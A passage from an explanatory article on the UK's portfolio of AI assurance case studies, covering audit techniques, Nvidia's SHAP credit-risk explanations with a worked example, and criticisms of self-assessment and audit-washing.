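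Other contributors check or advise on their clients' AI. *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* describes BABL AI's audits of hiring software. *Developing an explainability statement for an AI-enabled medical symptom checker* describes how Best Practice AI helped a digital health company explain its product in plain language, with advice from lawyers and feedback from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. According to HTN, Qualitest advised NHS England on where defects could enter an AI system during development, to prepare the health service before such systems arrived. Citadel AI's *Citadel and BSI partner to provide comprehensive AI assurance techniques* describes how the British Standards Institution uses Citadel's automated testing tools in its own assessments.

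The Alan Turing Institute contributed a method for justifying claims about an AI system's ethical properties, which it adapted from a form of structured argument used in fields such as aviation, according to Computer Weekly. Digital Catapult's contribution, *Ethics upskilling and tool development for startups*, covers training. Start-ups on its programme fill in a questionnaire about data ethics, and their answers generate a label that shows their progress.

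The fourteen entries varied so much that a reader who wanted to compare how different organisations did the same check would probably have found few examples.

### The eight techniques and the filters

DSIT defined eight techniques on the guidance page:

| Technique | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Anticipates a system's effects on equality, human rights, data protection, the environment or other matters |
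| Impact evaluation | Examines the same kinds of effect after an organisation has put the system into use |
| Bias audit | Looks for unfair bias in the data that goes into a system or the decisions that come out |
| Compliance audit | Reviews whether a company follows its own policies, outside regulations or the law |
| Certification | An independent body attests that a product, organisation or person has met objective standards |
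| Conformity assessment | Checks before a product reaches the market that it meets the expectations set for it |
| Performance testing | Measures a system against numerical requirements or benchmarks chosen in advance |
| Formal verification | Uses mathematics to establish whether a system satisfies a requirement |

The categories overlap. DSIT counts certification as a conformity assessment activity, and BABL AI describes the same audits as compliance audits, certifications and bias audits. A company can correctly call an audit of its own product a "bias audit", as in CDEI's 2021 account.

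Readers search by ticking options under six filters. By 2026 the options included nine types of AI, 18 sectors, ten business functions and eleven techniques. A bank that has to explain its lending decisions, for example, might tick "Financial and Insurance" and "Appropriate transparency and explainability". The eleven techniques are the original eight plus data assurance, risk assessment and assurance warranty, although the guidance page has no definition of the last two.

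The filter for principles is not fully dependable because similar case studies can be labelled differently. BABL AI developed its audits for New York City's Local Law 144, and its entry lists three of the UK principles: fairness, accountability and governance, and contestability and redress. Holistic AI's *NYC Bias Audits* is about audits under the same law, but it carries a note that the example "does not directly relate to the UK regulatory principles", so a search for fairness may miss it.

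### How Nvidia explained credit decisions

Nvidia's *Explainable AI for credit risk management* is about a method called SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Banks use machine learning to predict which borrowers will fail to repay, but it can be hard to see why a model rated a particular applicant as high risk. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs, showing how much each one raised or lowered it.

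The idea comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a group's winnings according to what each player contributed. Take an invented model with two inputs, heavy debt and missed payments. It predicts a 10% risk of default for someone with neither, 18% for someone with heavy debt alone, 14% for someone with missed payments alone, and 30% for someone with both. The applicant has both, so there are 20 percentage points to explain. How much each input adds depends on which one comes first:

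| Order | Debt adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 8 points (10 to 18) | 12 points (18 to 30) |
| Missed payments first | 16 points (14 to 30) | 4 points (10 to 14) |
| Average | 12 points | 8 points |

The two averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the 20-point rise. The order matters because debt and missed payments together add more than the sum of their separate effects. Alone, they would add 8 and 4 points, and the method splits the remaining 8 equally between them.

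An exact calculation has to consider every combination of inputs, so the amount of work grows quickly as inputs are added. Two inputs have four combinations, but 20 have more than a million, and a bank may want the answer for every loan on its books. According to Nvidia, this made SHAP too slow for commercial use at scale and meant it used too much computing power and energy. Nvidia therefore ran the calculations on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips it is best known for. It says a lender can then explain an entire portfolio "in minutes rather than days".

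Nvidia also grouped the explanations into clusters, so a risk manager can look at a whole set of cases as well as a single borrower. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and more than 20 universities took part in the project.

Nvidia says that the explanations can be produced quickly and within a reasonable budget, and that they are easy to adopt because data scientists in finance already know the underlying methods. It also says that a bank that understands its model better can control it better, which helps it comply with regulation.

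It also acknowledges three shortcomings of SHAP. The method needs a lot of computing, its results can be very sensitive to the input data unless developers take care over training, and in practice data scientists calculate only approximate Shapley values, which may lack the attractive mathematical properties of exact ones. Nvidia says that GPUs solve the first problem, but they don't solve the other two, which matter more to a customer whom a bank has refused.

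The entry doesn't include the name of any bank that used the method on its own customers. It also has no accuracy figures, measured running times or examples of a lender changing a model because of the explanations.

### Whether SHAP explains enough

Nvidia cautions that the "why" in a SHAP explanation is not causal. The invented applicant shows how easy this is to forget. SHAP attributes 12 points of risk to debt, so the applicant might expect paying it off to lower the prediction by 12 points. It would actually fall by 16 points, from 30% to 14%. The SHAP value is a fair division of the total, but a rejected applicant is most likely to want to know how much paying off the debt would change the prediction.

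*Risky Analysis*, a report by Kaye and Dixon (2023) for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, criticised the method much more strongly, calling SHAP and a similar method, LIME, "popular but faulty". Both explain a complicated model by approximating it with a simpler one, which can mislead. Whoever sets up the calculation must also decide which inputs count as players, and that choice affects the result. Kaye and Dixon also cited a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the values meant. Some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular.

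The survey is the most troubling of these points for the Portfolio because Nvidia lists customers, senior managers and regulators among the people its explanations can inform, and they are likely to know less about SHAP than data scientists do. Kaye and Dixon's observation that practitioners typically use SHAP to explain a single decision and not the whole model applies less to Nvidia, which analysed whole portfolios. SHAP may still help developers look for faults in a model, but it is a weak basis for telling a regulator that a bank's lending is transparent.

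The criticism also extended to the catalogues that publish such methods. By then, the OECD's catalogue had also published Nvidia's case study, as *Explainable AI for credit risk management* (2023), in an entry dated 11 September and credited to the Portfolio. Kaye and Dixon found 12 items in the OECD's catalogue that recommended SHAP, LIME or both, though Nvidia's was not necessarily one of them. They argued that catalogue hosts are gatekeepers and should check the quality of their catalogues' contents.

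*Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* reports that Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, told Andrews that the OECD agreed with the concerns but could not vet every tool and did not endorse any of them. She said it was working on a way for people to report problems. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has a disclaimer much like the Portfolio's. Nvidia's method therefore appeared in two official catalogues whose publishers did not claim to have tested it.

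### What a company's own account can show

A case study of this kind is good evidence that a technique exists and that an organisation says it used the technique in a certain way. That has some practical value. A team with several linked models could copy Shell's plan of testing them first separately and then together, and an employer could learn from BABL AI's case study what documents an auditor will want.

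The case studies are weak evidence that the techniques worked. Trilateral Research gives more figures than most contributors. It says that in a 2022 validation exercise, its CESIUM system identified 16 vulnerable children up to six months before anyone referred them. But the company does not say how many children the system flagged in total, or how many children at risk it missed. The result would be remarkable if the system flagged 20 children, but if it flagged 2,000, agencies would have had to look into 1,984 others to reach those 16, and some of those families might have come under suspicion for no reason. Trilateral's other figure, a capacity gain of at least 400%, is a forecast from a workshop.

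Both figures suggest that CESIUM may be useful, but neither shows that Trilateral's ethical impact assessment made it any fairer. Trilateral says it identified potential sources of bias in the data and created mitigations, but it doesn't say what the biases were or whether the mitigations reduced them.

The case studies cannot show how common a technique is, because the contributors volunteered. The format also favours positive accounts, because one of the standard headings is "Benefits to the organisation" and there is no equivalent heading for the people the AI makes decisions about.

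Some entries involve public documents that readers can judge for themselves without relying on the company's summary. BABL AI publishes its audit criteria along with its results, and Best Practice AI's client put the explainability statement on its website.

### Audit-washing and adversarial auditing

Computer Weekly's coverage of the launch also described a warning that the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had published in November 2022. The Fund argued that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst distracts from, or even excuses, the harm it should prevent, a problem known as "audit-washing". It found much of the technology industry's auditing unreliable because companies either assessed themselves or had outsiders assess them against their own goals instead of independent standards.

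Several of the Portfolio's entries fit the Fund's description, though the Fund wrote it before the Portfolio existed. Shell's developers designed and ran their own tests. Digital Catapult's start-ups answer questions about themselves. Logically AI and Trilateral Research applied their own frameworks to their own products. This is fine as engineering, and not testing the models would be far worse, but it becomes audit-washing when a company presents it to outsiders as proof that its AI is trustworthy.

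BABL AI's audits do best on both of the Fund's tests, because the auditor is independent and the criteria are public. Its staff inspect documents, interview employees, observe some of the company's bias testing and check samples of the data, then give an opinion of pass, minor remediations or fail. This process is close to the financial audit that CDEI used as its model in the Roadmap. The audits exist because New York requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year and publish the results. The UK had no equivalent requirement at the launch, and the portfolio was meant to support voluntary assurance.

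Even so, BABL AI admits that "companies can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without its auditors noticing. The auditors rely largely on what the client gives them and do not repeat the bias tests themselves.

Adversarial auditing is one response to that problem, and Computer Weekly pointed out that the Portfolio had no example of it. Eticas, an auditing firm in Barcelona, uses the term for evaluating a system from the outside when its owner will not let others examine it. An auditor might send a service many requests that differ in one respect and compare the answers. The owner cannot edit the evidence, but the auditor sees much less than an insider would. Eticas usually prefers audits that organisations carry out on their own systems. Its researcher Iliyana Nalbantova said that developers are often unwilling to do these internal audits because nothing requires them to,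 and that adversarial audits fill the gap.

The absence of adversarial audits is unsurprising in a collection that a trade association gathered from willing contributors. Such an audit usually concerns a company that did not ask for one, and the government might have been reluctant to publish accusations it had not checked. But CDEI could have described the method without naming a target. Leaving it out gave readers the impression that assurance always depends on the developer's cooperation.

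CDEI's defences against these criticisms were its disclaimer and the section on limitations. The disclaimer is on GOV.UK, but companies can advertise their inclusion without repeating it. In *8 Advai use-cases selected for CDEI AI Assurance portal*, Carruthers (2023) wrote for Advai, a British AI testing company, that its place in the Portfolio "underscores our commitment to responsible AI", but did not mention that inclusion is not an endorsement.

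The limitations sections are more useful, but they vary a great deal. Shell, among the most candid, reported that it lacked representative data for designing the tests and clear metrics or thresholds, so a test may produce a number without anyone knowing whether it is good enough. Logically AI wrote at much greater length, mostly about the difficulties of trustworthy AI in general, such as the accuracy that can be lost when a model is made easier to explain. Trilateral Research, whose system affects vulnerable children, wrote one sentence about the difficulty of finding bias in poor-quality data.

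Contributors deserve credit for admitting weaknesses, since their case studies are partly advertisements. But each organisation chose which weaknesses to admit, so the section on weaknesses is most informative about companies that were already honest. It only partly addresses the charge of audit-washing, and a comment from an outside reviewer on each entry would have addressed it better.

### Growth and ownership

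The Portfolio kept growing. Advai had eight entries in it by 12 December 2023, and Burges Salmon later put the total at 72, about five times the size of the first edition. That count came some time after CDEI had become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The number of organisations did not grow fivefold, since Advai alone accounted for a ninth of the total if all its entries were still there.

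The case studies also became easier to find abroad because the OECD lists the Portfolio as a partner in its own catalogue, alongside the European Commission and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The listing did not add a check on their quality.

The government was still maintaining the catalogue in April 2026, when it updated the search page, titled "Find out about artificial intelligence (AI) assurance techniques". GOV.UK listed DSIT as the owner in May. According to reports in September 2026, the government had abolished DSIT, so another department may have since taken over the catalogue.

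### The market five years on

Advai, BABL AI, Citadel AI and Holistic AI are the kind of firms that CDEI hoped to see by December 2026. All four sell some form of testing or audit. The Portfolio is a convenient place to find them, but buyers still lack a reliable way to tell which are good.

The government's own plans point to the same gap. In September 2025 DSIT published a new roadmap, this one for third-party assurance, with plans for a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for assurers. The consortium followed in June 2026, three years after participants at the Portfolio's launch called for certified assurers.
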